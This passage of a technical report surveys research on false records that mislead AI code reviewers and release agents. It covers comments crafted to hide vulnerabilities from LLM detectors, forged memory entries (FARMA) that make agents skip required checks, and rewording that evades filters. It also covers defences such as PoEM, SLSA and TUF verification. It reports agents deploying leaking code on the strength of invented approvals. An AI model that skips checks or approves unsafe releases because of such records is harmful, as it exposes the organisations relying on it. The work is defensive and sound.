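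*ALIBI* (Wu and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) found almost the opposite. An attacking model wrote functions that used a memory address without checking that it was valid, then added comments arguing that this was safe. It revised the comments for up to five rounds, using the detector's explanations. The attack hid 91% to 100% of the flaws that each of four AI vulnerability detectors had caught in the code without comments.

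Two of these detectors ran on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024, and the other two ran on small open models, so the figures are weak evidence about current frontier models. But the age of the models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Thornton also tested LLaMA 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, both from 2024, and found no significant effect on either.

A better explanation is that Thornton's comments did not change, while Wu and Nita-Rotaru's attacker learned from each rejection. Within a single study, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that unchanged claims almost always failed, while revised ones almost always passed. Thornton acknowledges that a real attacker could revise comments against a particular model.

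The code also differed in difficulty. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long, and conventional scanning tools could detect every flaw in them. DeepSeek's chat model caught 89% of these flaws when the code had no comments. In Liu and Gao's study, a model of the same name caught only 45% of the flaws in real functions when given no notes, though DeepSeek may have changed the model between the two studies. What someone wrote about the code should matter less when the flaw is obvious. Shahriar and colleagues similarly found that earlier scan verdicts had more influence when a flaw took several steps of reasoning to find than when it had a recognisable pattern.

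Besides difficulty and feedback, the studies differ in how the false claims reached the models. Liu and Gao's false notes were fixed too, yet they lowered detection. Those notes were presented as the output of an analysis tool, and the prompt described the analysis as exact for the function's code. Thornton's claims were comments in the code under review. A model may reasonably give more weight to analysis it has been told is exact than to a comment by an unknown author. If so, a false record is more dangerous when it comes through a channel the organisation has told the agent to trust.

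The amount of misleading text may also matter. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that detection fell to 53% when misleading comments made up less than 1% of a file, while heavy repetition raised suspicion. In a 30-line program, even one comment exceeds 1%. But file size could explain part of Cloudflare's result, because detection fell to 12–18% in files over 3 megabytes regardless of what the comments contained.

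Thornton's scoring method might also have hidden some failures. It counted a flaw as detected if the model's answer contained a keyword for that type of flaw. A model that repeated a comment's claim that there was "no injection risk" could therefore get credit for finding the injection flaw. Thornton checked 14 answers to the more elaborate comments and found one such case, but that sample is too small to show how often this happened.

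Nobody has varied all these factors in one experiment. The evidence is strongest for the attacker's use of feedback, because Alexopoulos and colleagues tested it directly. Thornton's result still matters because attackers commonly write one false comment without refining it, and that attack mostly fails on short programs with familiar flaws.

Naming a trusted tool may make a false claim only slightly more effective. Wu and Nita-Rotaru compared ten ways of presenting a false claim. Invented reports from well-known analysis tools succeeded in 70% to 74% of cases, and a plain one-line note succeeded in 69%. Invented test results did worse, at 46%, because detectors reasoned that passing tests might not cover every case. The most effective style, at 81%, was a step-by-step security analysis built on false premises.

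### Removing the claim or checking it separately

The simplest remedy is to tell the model not to trust the text around the code. Thornton found that such a warning reduced the number of new misses caused by misleading comments, across the models tested, from 14 under the standard prompt to 4. In the forged-metadata test, the detailed warning helped GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not Claude Sonnet 4.6. Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that instructions gave little protection against an attacker who kept revising the attack, and that the instructions sometimes made the attack more successful.

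Liu and Gao reworded each assurance as a claim that the model should verify, and deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances rose from 64% to 82%. On a new set of functions, the same wording raised it only from 38% to 45%, which could have been chance. The first result overestimated the effect because Liu and Gao had picked the best of four approaches on the same functions they used to test it.

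Checking the claims in a separate call, before the audit, worked better. The model compared each claim with the code and marked it as confirmed, refuted or unclear. The audit then included the refuted claims in a list of statements that the code contradicted. On 141 new vulnerable functions with false assurances, this raised deepseek-chat's detection from 54% to 66% and did not change its accuracy with true notes. For qwen-plus, the only other model tested, the gain was 6 points and not statistically significant. In earlier tests, deleting the refuted claims had helped less than showing them as refuted.

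When Alexopoulos and colleagues deleted the pull request's description, the tools caught half of the 32 attacks that had succeeded. When they also deleted the commit message (the author's short note on the change) and the code comments, the tools approved only the four changes that had passed with a neutral description. All three deletions were necessary for CodeRabbit, because either the commit message or the comments could carry the false argument.

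Removing all comments may also discard useful information. Thornton reports that DeepSeek's detection rate fell from 93% to 89% after comments were stripped, and advises against doing this. That is weak evidence of harm, because DeepSeek also scored 89% on uncommented code, and its rise to 93% with comments was not statistically significant. In Wu and Nita-Rotaru's tests, the strongest protection for all four detectors came from having a separate model remove only the comments that could not be verified from the visible code.

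Thornton's most effective defence was to run a conventional scanner first and ask the model to verify each warning. This recovered 47% of the flaws the models had missed. The result fits Liu and Gao's finding that models tend to investigate alarms. A scanner's assurance that code is safe needs more care, since a model may accept it without checking the code.

### From code review to deployment

All these studies concern code review. None measured how often an AI agent deploys a tampered artifact because of a false record, so their percentages can't be used to estimate that risk. The newest dated model they tested is from July 2026, and later models may behave differently.

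The studies show that a false assurance can change a model's decision even when the model could disprove it. A release agent often has less evidence, since it may read only the record and never open the image. A model that accepts false assurances about code it can see may not question one about a file it hasn't examined. An attacker who can run a copy of the agent could also test attacks on it first, as Alexopoulos and colleagues did with the review tools.

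Some questions in deployment are easier to settle than those in code review because they have exact answers. A clever argument can influence a judgement about whether code is vulnerable, but no argument in a release note changes whether two digests match. These experiments don't show how often an agent would check whether they match. None of them gave an agent forged notes in its own memory, and none left the final decision to a gate that ignores such arguments.

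These remedies only partly apply to release agents. A code reviewer can ignore the description of a change because it can still review the code. If a release agent ignores an unsigned scan report, it still has to find out whether anyone scanned the artifact. Liu and Gao's separate check can refute a claim about a line of code, but not a claim that someone ran a scan. The agent needs a signed statement about the scan, tied to the artifact's digest, or it has to run the scan again.

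## Do AI agents skip a check when their records say it was done?

A release agent often has to run its own check, such as scanning the billing image before deploying it. A language model retains nothing between calls, so an agent that works over many sessions keeps notes and rereads them. If a note records that the agent scanned this image on Monday, the agent can save time by skipping the scan on Tuesday. An attacker who can write to the notes can exploit this by adding a false record of a scan, without touching the scanner or giving the agent an order.

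### The FARMA attack

Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, call this the Forged Amplifying Rationale Memory Attack, or FARMA. The agents they studied keep facts in one store and a log of past decisions in another. Before each task, an agent retrieves the most relevant entries and adds them to the text it works from. The attacker can add entries, perhaps through a compromised plugin, but can't change the model, its instructions or its code, or watch it work.

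The attacker first adds a few entries that imitate the agent's own log and record a required check as already done. These entries contain no order to skip anything, so a filter that looks for such orders doesn't catch them. The attacker then adds more entries that cite the first ones as precedent. This makes the agent more likely to retrieve a forged entry and makes the practice look established. It also defeats outlier detection, because the forged entries become the norm.

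The researchers tested three agents. One had to validate patient records before importing them, one had to look up evidence when answering questions, and one had to compare products when shopping. They ran each task with a clean memory and again with a forged one. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent acted safely with the clean memory and unsafely with the forged one.

Against the medical agent, FARMA succeeded in all 50 trials on each of GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. On GPT-4o-mini, the only model tested in the other two settings, it succeeded in 52% of question-answering trials and 48% of shopping trials. The researchers attribute the lower rates to the other evidence those two agents could see, such as retrieved passages or product listings, while the medical agent had only the forged history. A release agent that reads a ticket and its own notes is in much the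 same position as the medical agent.

### SENTINEL, a filter for forged entries

The same paper proposes a defence, SENTINEL, that screens entries before they enter the memory. Four of its five layers look at keywords, suspicious patterns and the declared source. FARMA's entries pass them because they avoid the keywords and carry the agent's own name as their source. The remaining layer, the Reasoning Guard, gives each entry a score for each of five signals:

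- log-style text that comes from an outside source;
- a claim about more past runs than the memory contains;
- many phrases typical of known forgeries;
- a claim of perfect results over a long history;
- an opening that matches the format of known forgeries.

The guard averages the five scores, which run from 0 to 1, and rejects the entry if the average exceeds 0.5. At least three signals must therefore respond for the guard to reject it. The first doesn't respond to an attacker who can write under the agent's name, and the attacker chooses the words and numbers that the other four depend on.

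SENTINEL reduced FARMA's success rate to 0% with the medical and shopping agents and to 6% with the question-answering agent. It rejected none of 326 genuine entries. But the researchers had built its phrase list from FARMA's templates. When they tested a paraphrased version of the attack, written with knowledge of the filter, SENTINEL gave no significant protection, and they left that problem open.

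### What happens when the attacker rewords the notes

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, rebuilt the three scenarios and ran them on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, using overt forgeries and reworded ones that avoid SENTINEL's signals. They also tested three other defences. One drops notes that look unusual, one keeps only notes with a valid signature from an authorised writer, and one ignores memory and always runs the check. The table gives the attack's success rate under each defence, pooled over the three scenarios. The last column shows how often the agent could still skip a check that really had run.

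| Defence | Overt notes, all three models | Reworded, GPT-4o | Reworded, GPT-4o-mini | Reworded, Llama-3.1-8B | Legitimate skips kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99% | 44% | 99–100% |
| SENTINEL | 0% | 99% | 99% | 43% | 66–67% |
| Drop unusual notes | 78% | 85% | 85% | 43% | 100% |
| Require signed notes | 100% | 99% | 99% | 44% | 98–100% |
| Always run the check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
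| Proof-of-Execution Memory | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99–100% |

SENTINEL stopped every overt forgery but none of the reworded ones. A false note can match a true one word for word, as with the line `integrity verified: true` in a release report, so a filter that checks only the wording has to admit both or reject both. SENTINEL also rejected genuine notes written in the style of an audit log, one of the three styles tested, which eliminated a third of the legitimate skips. Apparently, few of the 326 genuine entries in the original evaluation were in that style.

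Signatures failed as a defence because the attacker had taken over a component with permission to write to memory, so the forged notes carried valid signatures. Always running the check is the simplest defence, and it may be the best one for a quick check such as recomputing a digest. Being unable to skip a check that was already done matters more when the check is an hour-long scan.

To rule out lucky wording, Rahman and Kim also gave a language model SENTINEL's list of signals and had it write the notes. After each attempt, the model was told whether the filter had caught the note or the agent had not believed it. For all three target models, the first batch of eight notes included one that passed the filter and fooled the agent.

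The absolute rates should be read with some caution. Overt forgeries succeeded every time in all three rebuilt scenarios, whereas the original attack worked only about half the time on the question-answering and shopping agents, so the rebuilt versions may have been easier to fool. All the models in both papers also date from 2024.

### Proof-of-Execution Memory

Rahman and Kim's own defence, Proof-of-Execution Memory (PoEM), doesn't read the notes at all. It keeps a separate log of the checks that have actually run. Only the trusted code that carries out the agent's actions may write to this log. The model can't write to it, and neither can a plugin that has access to the agent's memory. Whenever that code runs a check, it appends an entry and computes an authentication code for it:

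```
m_i = HMAC_k(a_i ‖ x_i ‖ s_i ‖ p_i),   where p_i = m_(i−1)
```

a_i is the action, such as a scan, x_i is the subject of the action, s_i is the step number, and p_i is the code of the previous entry, or a fixed starting value for the first entry. The sign ‖ joins the fields together. HMAC is a keyed hash, which works like a digest except that computing it requires the secret key k. The trusted code holds k, so an attacker who reaches the log file can't add a valid entry, or change an old one without breaking the chain.

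The log comes into play when the agent decides to skip a check:

1. The agent proposes to skip check S for subject x.
2. The trusted code recomputes the chain. If any code fails to match, it runs the check.
3. If the chain is intact, it looks for an entry with action S and subject x.
4. If it finds one, it allows the skip. Otherwise it runs the check.

In the billing example, a forged note about Monday's scan could still lead the agent to propose skipping the scan, but the trusted code would find no matching entry and run it.

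No forgery succeeded against PoEM on any model, and PoEM never refused a skip that a genuine entry supported. These results follow largely from the design, since the trusted code overrules the model, but they show that the implementation works. PoEM also withstood three attacks aimed at it: an entry written without the key, a genuine entry for a different subject, and a note that the item was exempt from checking. A simplified version that ignored the subject and the chain failed against the first two. With 1,000 entries in the log, the lookup took about 1.5 milliseconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for a call to the model.

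PoEM protects only the decisions that its designers have connected to it. If a forged note leads the billing agent to take another harmful action, such as adding the attacker's key to the list of trusted signers, PoEM won't intervene unless the designers have connected that action too. The guarantee also fails if the attacker obtains the key PoEM relies on or can trigger the trusted code.

For a release agent, the subject would need to be the image's digest, not its tag. The formula also has no field for the result, so a scan that found malware could justify skipping the check unless the log records only passes. Entries never expire, even though a scan from June can't detect a vulnerability discovered in July. Because the same secret key writes and checks the codes, the log can't serve as proof to an outsider, who would need signed records of the agent's tool calls.

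### Do current agents recheck their notes?

Nobody appears to have repeated FARMA on models released in 2026, but several studies have examined parts of the problem in such models. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) planted false details and instructions, such as a supplier's new bank account, in documents that an office assistant read. With no defence, the share of these plants that later caused a wrong action was 2% for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 28% for GPT-6.1 Terra, 41% for GPT-6 Luna, 43% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from 2025.

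Most of that spread arose at the stage where the models select what to save. Llama saved every planted item and Haiku saved 6%. FARMA's attacker bypasses this stage by writing directly to the memory, so Haiku's 2% is no evidence that it would resist FARMA. The test is more informative about what happens once a false note is in the memory. When the software labelled each note as trusted or untrusted, the success rate fell to 0% or 1% for four models but was still 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When the software also enforced the labels, no planted item succeeded unless the simulated user approved it. This protection depends on labels that the attacker can't write, but in FARMA the attacker fills in the label.

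Agents may also leave a note unchecked when a single request would retrieve the evidence behind it. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, six notes inherited from earlier work and let them look up the sources of two. One note prohibited an action, but a newer record had withdrawn the prohibition. The models looked up that note's source in 20% of episodes, less than the 33% expected from random choice. When the prohibition was deleted from the same note, they looked up its source in 67%. When the prohibition was out of date, they followed it in 77% of episodes.

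In all 32 episodes in which the models chose to look up the outdated note, they followed the newer record. With four lookups instead of two, they reached the note's source in 89% of episodes. The notes were outdated but not forged, and following them made the agent too cautious, so the study doesn't measure how often agents skip a safety check. It suggests that an agent short of time will check the notes that look less settled, and a forged note that a scan is complete would look settled.

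A record of an agent's own earlier doubts can protect it from false evidence. In *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026), two GPT-5.6 models given fabricated evidence of a matching checksum went ahead in only 1 of 10 runs when their own earlier, sceptical inspection was still on record. Ten runs are too few to establish a rate, but the result is consistent with FARMA, which worked best when the agent had nothing to weigh against the forged history.

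A misleading note can also appear without an attacker. Long-running agents summarise their notes, and a summary may keep a claim but drop its warning. For example, "the requester reports a completed scan" could reach the release agent as "scan completed". Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, asked models to approve risky actions that came with a statement of authorisation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash approved 6% of the actions when the statement was marked as unverified and 98.5% when it wasn't. When Hu had five models compress such notes for storage, they lost the warning in 36% to 90% of cases. Zhan and Guo (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, found the same kind of loss in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

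### Are more capable models easier to fool?

In Rahman and Kim's main run, reworded notes fooled GPT-4o in 295 of 300 trials and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in 133 of 300. They call this a capability paradox and conclude that the threat grows as models improve. In their explanation, the reworded notes only imply that someone has done the check, and a weaker model misses the implication. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) reports a similar pattern for malicious instructions in an agent's tool descriptions. The five most capable models carried out the instructions in over 89% of cases, while weaker ones such as Qwen3 32B sometimes failed to follow the steps.

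This is weak evidence for a general rule. Overt forgeries fooled Llama-3.1-8B in all 180 trials, so the small model was no more sceptical than the OpenAI models once it understood the claim. The gap also narrowed when a language model wrote the notes for each target. Of those notes, 77% worked on GPT-4o and 62% on Llama, though both rates are rough because the search stopped after ten successes. Comparing one small model from Meta with two from OpenAI also can't separate the effect of capability from that of differences in training.

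Results on newer models don't consistently improve or worsen with capability. In Motwani's test, Claude Sonnet 5.5 did far worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, but Llama 4 Maverick did worse than both. Haiku was also cautious with genuine information, saving only three of eight legitimate payout accounts. In the code-review experiments, a flat assertion that code was free of a flaw misled GPT-4o-mini far more than it misled Claude Opus 4.5.

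Hu's figures for the Qwen2.5 family, an older series of open models, suggest how these findings might fit together. When the authorisation was marked as unverified, the 14-billion-parameter model approved 9% of risky actions and the 3-billion-parameter model approved 99%. Without the mark, they approved 98% and nearly 100%. Greater capability may therefore help an agent weigh contrary evidence but give it little protection when it has only the false record. However, the pattern wasn't smooth across the five Qwen models, and the test used statements about permission rather than completed checks. A proper test would give the same forged notes to several sizes of one current model family, with and without contrary evidence in view.

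### Tests of agents that deploy or install software

No published experiment appears to have given release agents valid, forged and missing attestations and recorded what the agents deployed. Two studies cover parts of the question.

In *They'll Verify. They Just Won't Act*, a paper from the security company Senthex, Sidot (2026) tested a pipeline of five AI agents, the last of which approved and deployed code. An outsider requested a feature that would leak the company's secrets and falsely stated that the security team had already approved it. The pipeline deployed the leaking code in 4 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for a cruder version of the request, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent that scanned the code for security problems blocked about 20% of the changes when the request cited the false approval and 35% when it was cruder, a difference that could also be chance.

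The paper's headline figure, 11 deployments in 20 runs, comes from a version of the pipeline without the scanning agent. In some approval notes, the agents mentioned the dangerous code and cited the invented approval as their reason for accepting it. Most of the models were older, such as GPT-4o. The approval was unsigned text, so the study provides no evidence about attestations.

*Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (Shan, 2026) did use attestations, and it tested agents that install software. Shan copied six research projects and gave each copy a valid signature or attestation, one from the wrong signer, or none. The assistants were asked only to install the software, and Shan scored them from logs of the files they opened and the commands they ran. In the main study, which used three models, the assistants opened a signature, an attestation or another provenance file before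 deciding whether to install in 9 of 1,920 trials. All nine were among Claude Sonnet 5's 360 trials. A smaller test added Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi-K2.6, and only Kimi opened such a file, once in 72 trials. No assistant ran a command to verify anything in any of the 2,114 trials.

The study therefore can't show whether the assistants would have recognised a wrong signer, because none of them got as far as checking. Several features of the test may have lowered the figures. An older open model that usually finished in two steps accounted for 1,200 of the trials, the containers had no network access, and most installations failed because other packages were missing. A release agent whose instructions require a valid attestation might well look for one, but the assistants in Shan's study, which were told only to install the software, rarely did.

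## What must be verified before an artifact is released?

None of the coding assistants in Shan's study ran a verification command, but running one would have achieved little by itself. A verification program compares the billing image and its attestations with rules the company has already set, such as who may sign and which repository the code must come from. Without those rules, the program can only confirm that some signature is valid.

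Version 1.2 of the SLSA specification (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025 and still current, describes most of the necessary checks. It offers less protection against evidence that is genuine but out of date. The Update Framework (TUF), a specification for securing software update systems, addresses that problem in detail.

### Decisions to make in advance

The online shop might record its decisions about the billing service in a policy file like this one, in which every name is invented:

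```json
{
  "artifact": "https://registry.shop.example/billing",
  "trust_root": {
    "sigstore_instance": "https://sigstore.shop.example",
    "identity_provider": "https://login.shop.example",
    "build_signer": "release-pipeline@shop.example",
    "builder_id": "https://ci.shop.example/release",
    "trusted_up_to_build_level": 3
  },
  "expected": {
    "build_type": "https://ci.shop.example/image-build/v1",
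    "repository": "https://git.shop.example/payments/billing",
    "workflow": "release.yml",
    "ref": "refs/heads/main"
  },
  "required": ["provenance", "scan", "approval"],
  "minimum_build_level": 2,
  "maximum_scan_age_days": 7
}
```

The `trust_root` block specifies the only signer the company accepts for builds. A full file would also specify the signers for scans and approvals. The first three entries follow Sigstore's advice to decide which instance, identity provider and identities to expect. The instance matters because anyone can run a copy of Sigstore's software and issue certificates in any name.

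The `expected` block describes a normal build of the billing service. These expectations belong to the service's name and carry over from one version to the next, while provenance belongs to a single artifact. SLSA's *Build* guidance on verification describes three ways to arrive at them:

- With trust on first use, the verifier accepts the first version it sees and raises an alert when the provenance of a later version differs. This needs no preparation, but if the first version was malicious, the attacker's repository becomes the standard.
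- The producer can set the expectations through an authenticated channel, with some protection against one person changing them alone.
- The package's name can be tied permanently to a source repository, which then holds all the other settings. The Go programming language works this way, since a Go package's name is the location of its repository.

The shop produces the billing service itself, so it can write down the expected values. An agent that installs an unfamiliar outside package may have to rely on trust on first use. In either case, neither the pipeline nor the release agent should be able to edit the policy file.

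A company still needs these checks if its registry accepts uploads only from its own pipeline. SLSA recommends requiring an explicit attestation of an artifact's origin and advises against inferring the origin from access settings, because such settings are very hard to get right.

### The procedure in nine steps

With the policy file in place, a program can check the image as follows:

1. Fetch the image once and compute its digest from the bytes. A digest in the ticket, the manifest or the registry's listing is only somebody's claim about those bytes.
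2. Find every attestation on the required list and check the signature on its envelope. A missing attestation or an unsigned statement ends the procedure. Until the signature passes, anyone could have written the contents, so the program should not act on them.
3. Match the signer to the trust root. A valid signature from an unknown key proves only that somebody has a key.
4. Check the entry in the transparency log. The entry proves that the signature is on public record, and a trusted time shows that the certificate was valid when the signer used it.
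5. Compare the attestation's subject with the digest from step 1. A trusted signer may have made a true statement about a different image.
6. Check the predicate type. The same field can mean different things in a build record and a scan report, and a genuine build record cannot take the place of a missing scan.
7. Compare the contents with the written expectations. For provenance, these cover the builder, the source repository, the workflow and the branch. For a scan, they cover the scanner and the result. An honest builder will sign a truthful record of building the wrong code.
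8. Check freshness. An old image and its old attestations still match each other perfectly.
9. Deploy the image by the digest from step 1. By the time the servers fetch it, the tag may point to something else.

The program repeats steps 2 to 8 for each required attestation and admits the image only if all of them pass. If a check cannot run, for example, because the program has no key for the log, the program rejects the image. A configuration file kept outside the image needs its own digest and attestation.

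The image should be named by digest even before deployment. Since version 2.0, the signing tool cosign has printed a warning when someone signs a container image by its tag, according to Sigstore's release announcement.

Step 4 is complicated because a Sigstore certificate has usually expired by the time anyone checks it. According to the documentation of a Sigstore library on Docs.rs, the verifier first establishes when the signature was made, then checks that the certificate was valid at that time. Without this check, an attacker who recovered an old private key could keep signing with its expired certificate.

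Each entry in the original version of Rekor, Sigstore's log, included a signed time. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log that costs less to run. Entries in the new log have no signed time, according to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, so the time must come from a separate timestamp authority, a service that signs a digest together with the current time. NVIDIA's release tool will not sign to the new log without a timestamp authority.

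### Builder, source, workflow and branch

Step 7 depends on the contents of the provenance. For the billing image, the predicate might look like this:

```json
{
  "buildDefinition": {
    "buildType": "https://ci.shop.example/image-build/v1",
    "externalParameters": {
      "repository": "https://git.shop.example/payments/billing",
      "workflow": "release.yml",
      "ref": "refs/heads/main"
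    },
    "internalParameters": { "machine": "build-17" },
    "resolvedDependencies": [
      {
        "uri": "git+https://git.shop.example/payments/billing",
        "digest": { "gitCommit": "5d02...91ab" }
      }
    ]
  },
  "runDetails": {
    "builder": { "id": "https://ci.shop.example/release" },
    "metadata": { "finishedOn": "2026-12-01T09:21:00Z" }
  }
}
```

The `builder.id` identifies the build platform, including everyone and everything the reader must trust to run the build faithfully and record it truthfully. A program should accept it only with the right signer.

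The `externalParameters` are the values a user of the platform supplied when starting the build. SLSA treats them as untrusted, even when the platform is trusted, because an attacker who can start a build can choose them. The platform accurately records whatever values the attacker chose, so the reader has to notice that they are wrong. The `buildType` defines how to interpret these values.

Suppose an engineer is allowed to push experimental code to a side branch without review. If the engineer, or someone with the engineer's password, runs the release workflow on that branch, the provenance will show the right builder and repository, and only `ref` will differ from the policy.

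Programs that read attestations normally ignore fields they don't recognise, so that old programs still work with new formats. SLSA makes an exception for `externalParameters`, where an unknown field should cause the check to fail, because an unexpected parameter such as `extra_build_flags` might change what the build produces. SLSA also warns against recording a list of commands there, since the commands change from build to build and nobody can say in advance what they should be. Keeping the commands in a file in the repository and checking the repository is easier.

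The `internalParameters` are values that the platform set for itself, which help with debugging. Readers don't need to check them because they already trust the platform. The `resolvedDependencies` list what the build downloaded, including the exact commit. Even at SLSA's highest build level, this list may be incomplete, so the image may contain a vulnerable library that isn't listed.

### How much can a builder's provenance be trusted?

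All of these fields are only as reliable as the platform that wrote them. SLSA's *Build* track grades platforms on a scale from L0 to L3:

| Level | What it requires | What it takes to forge the provenance |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | There may be no provenance at all |
| L1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned or incomplete | Trivial |
| L2 | A hosted build platform generates and signs the provenance | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
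| L3 | The platform also keeps builds from influencing one another and keeps the signing key away from the build's own commands | Exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers |

An attestation doesn't prove the SLSA level it claims. The verifier's trust root sets a maximum level for each pair of signer and builder, based on someone's assessment of the build platform. In one of SLSA's examples, a builder claims L3 but the verifier trusts it only up to L2.

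SLSA's procedure treats provenance as L1 by default if the trust root has no entry for the signer and builder. SLSA describes L1 provenance as trivial to forge, so a program that looks up the level but doesn't require a minimum could admit an image from an unknown builder. The billing policy avoids this by requiring at least L2.

The difference between L2 and L3 matters for a pipeline that many projects or employees share. At L2, a hostile build could alter the next build or steal the signing key. L3 requires defences against both, but not against an attacker who controls the platform itself, such as a malicious insider.

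Build levels also don't cover what happens before the build, so version 1.2 added a separate Source Track. Its Level 2 concerns the history and provenance of the source code, and its Level 3 concerns technical controls that the source platform enforces continuously. A company that wants evidence of how its code was reviewed can also require a source attestation.

### Rollback and expiry

Version 3.5 of the billing service, with its known vulnerability and its genuine attestations, passes steps 1 to 7.

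Accurate provenance stays accurate because it describes a past build, but a scan goes out of date, which is why the billing policy accepts one for only seven days. If a scan report has no date, its signature time shows only the latest the scan could have run, since the team could have signed an old result.

An age limit wouldn't stop every rollback, because somebody may have rescanned version 3.5 yesterday. The program also has to know which version is current. In a TUF repository, that information comes from four signed files:

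| File | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Root | The keys that may sign each of the files, and how many must sign |
| Targets | The digest and size of every artifact that clients may install |
| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file |
| Timestamp | The version number of the snapshot file and usually its digest |

The version numbers belong to the signed files, not to the software. Suppose the shop lists its one approved billing image in the targets file. The program last accepted version 212 of the timestamp file, version 58 of the snapshot file and version 41 of the targets file, which lists the digest `a41c...`. An attacker controls the server but none of the keys, and wants the program to install version 3.5 of the image, whose digest appeared in version 37 of the targets file.

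If the attacker serves a complete set of old files, the timestamp file's version will be below 212, and the program will report a rollback. Serving the current timestamp file with an old snapshot fails because the snapshot's version doesn't match the one listed in the timestamp file. Serving the current snapshot with the old targets file fails because the snapshot lists version 41. TUF calls combining old and current files in this way a mix-and-match attack.

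The attacker could instead keep serving the current files forever, so that the program never learns of an urgent fix. To prevent this, each file has an expiry date, on the principle in The Update Framework's *Security* page that trust "should expire if it is not renewed." When the program receives an expired file, it stops and reports a possible freeze attack.

A company sometimes needs to return to an old version of its software because the new one is broken. Under TUF, it can sign version 42 of the targets file and list the old image there. The program accepts the old image because the targets file that lists it is new.

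The timestamp file expires often and must be signed again each time, so the owners keep its key on a connected machine. An attacker who steals this key gains little, because it can't approve a new artifact. The root and targets keys can, and TUF advises keeping them offline. To replace root keys, the owners sign the new root file with enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the program checks for two from the old set and three from the new. A program that has been switched off for a year can check each intermediate root file this way until it has verified the latest one.

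A status page that Thomson Reuters (2026) generated on 9 June for its own TUF repository showed that the timestamp file would expire on 16 June and the snapshot on 18 June, while the root and targets files were valid for about another year. If automated signing had failed that day and nobody had repaired it, clients would have begun refusing updates a week later. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls these regular signatures the most controversial part of TUF because they address a fairly narrow threat. Regular signing still seems worthwhile for a billing service, because a server stuck on a vulnerable version looks healthy from the outside.

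TUF relies on some other trusted route to get the first root file to the program. An attacker who controls the network can still block updates, although the program will detect this. The targets file also doesn't record how anyone built the artifact, so TUF complements provenance but can't replace it. A project can use both. FINOS's *Tool release metadata v1*, a specification for distributing a project's tools, uses TUF for signatures, versions, expiry and target hashes, and adds the project's own release information to the signed targets file.

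### Relying on a verification summary

The nine steps require all the original evidence, which the reader often doesn't have. Oracle's *How to use Verification Summary Attestations* gives the example of the Graal Development Kit, whose developers keep the details of their build pipeline confidential but want customers to know that someone has checked it. They therefore publish a verification summary, the signed result of that check. A summary can also save each customer from having to check the provenance of every dependency.

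This is the legitimate form of the claim that an image has already been checked. For the billing image, its fields might contain the following:

| Field | Required? | Value for the billing image | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `verifier` | Yes | `https://verify.shop.example` | Who carried out the verification |
| `resourceUri` | Yes | `https://registry.shop.example/billing` | What the artifact is for, normally the address where readers fetch it |
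| `policy` | Yes | Address and digest of the billing policy | Which rules the verifier applied; the digest is recommended but not required |
| `verificationResult` | Yes | `PASSED` | `PASSED` or `FAILED` |
| `verifiedLevels` | Yes | `SLSA_BUILD_LEVEL_3` | The highest level reached in each track |
| `timeVerified` | No | `2026-12-01T10:05:00Z` | When the verification took place |
| `inputAttestations` | No | Digests of the provenance and scan | All the attestations the verifier used |
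| `dependencyLevels` | No | 12 at L3, 4 at L1 | How many dependencies reached each level |
| `slsaVersion` | No | `1.2` | Which version of SLSA the verifier followed |

If `dependencyLevels` is missing, the verifier makes no claim about dependencies. If the field is present but empty, the verifier claims that the artifact has no dependencies.

A signed summary still needs checking, and SLSA makes seven steps mandatory:

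1. Check the envelope's signature against the trust root.
2. Compare the subject with the digest of the artifact.
3. Check that the predicate type is the one for verification summaries.
4. Check that the named verifier goes with the key that made the signature, since one signer may sign for several verifiers.
5. Compare `resourceUri` with the expected address.
6. Check that the result is `PASSED`.
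7. Check that `verifiedLevels` contains the level the reader requires.

The sixth step is easy to forget. A verifier can also sign a summary for an artifact it rejects, so an agent that looks only for a valid summary from a trusted verifier could deploy an image that failed. In the seventh step, a program that requires L2 should also accept a summary that lists only L3, because each level includes the ones below it.

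None of the seven steps checks when the artifact was verified or under which policy. A summary would pass them all even if it were two years old or the verifier had issued it under rules since found too weak. SLSA lets readers check more fields if their purpose requires it. A release agent needs these extra checks, so the billing policy should set a maximum age, reject summaries without `timeVerified`, and specify the digest of the policy it expects.

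How well a summary can replace the provenance depends on what the verifier evaluated. In one SLSA example, the reader leaves the whole decision to the verifier, and the summary lists the level as unevaluated. SLSA compares this to traditional code signing, because the reader learns only that a trusted party accepted the artifact. In another example, the summary shows at least Build L2, and checking it protects the reader against the same threats as checking the provenance directly.

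Neither summary would show that anyone had scanned the billing image for vulnerabilities. The verifier could record a passed scan with a custom value such as `SHOP_SCAN_PASSED`, which SLSA allows as long as the value doesn't begin with `SLSA_`. The billing policy would then have to require this value, and the company would have to be satisfied with the verifier's definition of a passed scan.

A summary can therefore replace the original evidence if the reader trusts the verifier, the policy covers the reader's question and the result is recent enough. The reader still has to calculate the digest of its own copy of the artifact. The harbour company that installs the tide program has good reason to rely on a summary, because it can't see inside the tide team's pipeline. The shop already holds the evidence for its own billing image, so relying on a summary would save a little computing time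 but add another party that an attacker could compromise.

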